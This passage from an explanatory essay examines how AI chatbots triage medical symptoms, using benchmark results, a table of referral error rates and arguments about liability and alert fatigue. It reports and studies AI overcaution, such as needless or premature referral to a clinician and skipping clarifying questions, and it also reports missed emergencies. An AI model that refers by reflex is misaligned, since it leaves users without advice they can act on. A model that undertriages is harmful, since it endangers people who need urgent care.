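Better information can reduce both kinds of error. Jia, Omar and colleagues ran the Mount Sinai test on OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors, in *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test* (2026). Weilnhammer and colleagues report that OpenEvidence undertriaged 25% of emergencies when the descriptions gave only symptoms, but none when they included measurements. Both sets of descriptions covered the same few emergencies, so the exact figures mean little, but a glucose reading does help to identify ketoacidosis.

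A chatbot can ask for missing facts, and a question is most useful when the answer could move p across the threshold. *CARE-Bench* tests whether models ask when facts are missing. Its 500 cases, adapted mainly from medical consultations and patients' questions, reveal each patient's story in up to three steps. At each step, the model should ask for more information or recommend self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care.

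Chatbots often do several of these at once. In the earlier dizziness example, ChatGPT-5.5 first recommended rest, water and something light to eat. It then told the user to call 911 if the dizziness was severe or came with any of about a dozen danger signs, listed common causes, and finally asked questions. The questions should have come first, with a short warning about the most dangerous signs.

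When the right step was to ask for more information, the 11 models did so only 19% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. Most often, the models recommended a non-urgent appointment instead. The test's limit of about 225 words per reply may partly explain the low rates, because it could have cut off questions at the end.

Four of the models, tested with the short instruction, show the trade-off between errors.

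| Model | Didn't recommend a clinician when it should have, % | Recommended a clinician needlessly or too soon, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.8 | 35.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 63.7 | 14.6 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 26.0 | 44.7 |

GPT-5.5 rarely failed to recommend a clinician but often recommended one too soon, while Gemini Pro often failed to recommend one but rarely did so too soon. HuatuoGPT-o1, an open medical model, did worse than Claude Haiku 4.5 on both measures, and changing its threshold for recommending a clinician wouldn't fix that alone. The "too soon" cases include some where the model should have asked a question first, and some of those patients would have turned out to need a clinician.

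### Is routine referral harmful?

An adviser can't simply refer everyone, because needless visits can do harm. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment*, the position paper mentioned earlier, that "better safe than sorry" can be dangerous for people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Alarming advice can feed repeated checking and reassurance seeking. It can also lead to needless tests, which carry their own risks. Some people who fear contamination may avoid clinics even when they need one.

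One of their test questions came from a user whose chest pain had turned out to be benign more than 20 times. For this person, p is probably low and C is unusually high, because another visit may strengthen the habit of checking. Both are reasons for a higher threshold for sending them to a clinician. But people with health anxiety can have heart attacks too, so a chatbot should still ask whether anything about the pain has changed.

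Guo and colleagues' own test of three chatbots is weak evidence that such harm is common. It used 21 questions based on the concerns of two members of the research team who have or have had obsessive-compulsive disorder, and it didn't measure users' anxiety. One researcher labelled the replies, and a second checked ten of them. They disagreed about whether five of the ten encouraged "what if" thinking, and neither thought the other five did. The evidence that people act on overcautious advice is better, at least in experiments. In Kopka and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's advice led people to choose more urgent care and halved correct answers in the self-care cases.

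Routine referral also fails people who can't get an appointment, because they can't act on "see your doctor". Robert Wachter, a doctor in San Francisco, told Riddle that advice from AI is "substantially better than nothing", but this depends on the advice including more than a referral. Someone without a doctor may need to know whether a pharmacist could help, what they can safely do at home, and which symptoms justify the cost of an emergency visit.

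People may also learn to ignore warnings after frequent false alarms. *CARE-Bench* cites research on alert fatigue, in which clinicians override many of the automated warnings they see about medication. In the example with 1,000 users, at least 635 people who could have stayed at home would get advice to seek care, compared with at most 20 who had an emergency. Someone who had followed such advice several times and been fine each time might well ignore it when they did need care. However, the cited research is about clinicians, who see far more warnings than most chatbot users.

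The case for caution is that a missed emergency can kill someone, while most needless visits waste time and money. Yamin and colleagues point out that hospital protocols for strokes, sepsis and heart attacks deliberately accept false alarms. A chatbot has less information about the patient than a hospital does, which may also justify a lower threshold for referral. Adam Rodman, the Boston internist who encourages patients to tell him about their AI use, goes further and discourages people from using AI to triage emergencies at all.

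Developers also have a legal reason to be cautious. A family might sue over a missed heart attack, but few people would sue over a wasted evening in a waiting room. If C is close to zero for the developer, so is C ÷ (C + L), and the developer's safest policy is to refer nearly everyone. Guo and colleagues attribute overcautious replies to concerns about liability, though they don't show that those concerns are the cause. Liability can benefit users when it makes a company care more about missed emergencies, but it can also encourage vague advice to see a doctor soon, which gives the company some protection while leaving a person with an emergency at home.

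The case for caution is therefore much stronger for emergencies than for routine appointments. A chatbot could have a low threshold for sending people to hospital and a much higher one for telling them to see a doctor "just to be safe".

### What a useful referral contains

An honest referral includes enough information for people to act on, and enough reasoning for them to notice if the advice doesn't fit their case. The example below is for someone with type 1 diabetes who has missed some insulin and feels sick and very thirsty. It follows the advice models gave in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study.

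| Part of the referral | Example |
|---|---|
| What to do | Check your blood glucose and ketones now, and arrange to see a clinician. |
| How soon | Be seen today, even if you start to feel better. |
| Why | Missed insulin can cause diabetic ketoacidosis, which can become dangerous within hours. |
| What would change the advice | Go to the emergency department now if the readings are high, you can't check them, or you start vomiting. |
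| Summary to take along | Type 1 diabetes, the insulin doses missed, when the symptoms began, and the latest readings. |

Researchers have tested some of these parts, mostly by scoring what models write. To improve advice on what to do and how soon, Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to consider how serious a condition might be separately from how quickly someone needed to be seen. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 chose an acceptable level of care in 90% and 88% of the Mount Sinai vignettes, the highest scores in the study. These results come from a single run, and no patients read the advice.

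Giving a reason lets the user check the advice, as long as the reason and the advice agree. When ChatGPT Health described early respiratory failure and then advised waiting, a careful reader might have noticed the contradiction, but a person struggling to breathe could easily have missed it. The experiments on explanations in the previous section tested whether people accepted an answer, not whether they went to hospital.

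Models' answers already often include conditions that would change the advice. About 60% of the free-text answers in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study made more urgent care depend on something the patient still had to check or report. A clinician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe, though the researchers warn that this small sample doesn't establish that any model is safe. A condition is useful only if the patient can check it, and a list of a dozen danger signs may be too long for someone who feels ill. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want tests in which the model can ask questions and receive scripted answers before it gives its final advice, which they call the most important missing experiment in research on AI triage.

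Summaries have the most direct support from users, since structured preparation made people in Google's trial more likely to feel ready for their appointments. Rodman told Riddle that just before or after seeing a doctor is a good time to use a chatbot. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* lists preparing questions for an appointment among the low-stakes uses where chatbots can help.
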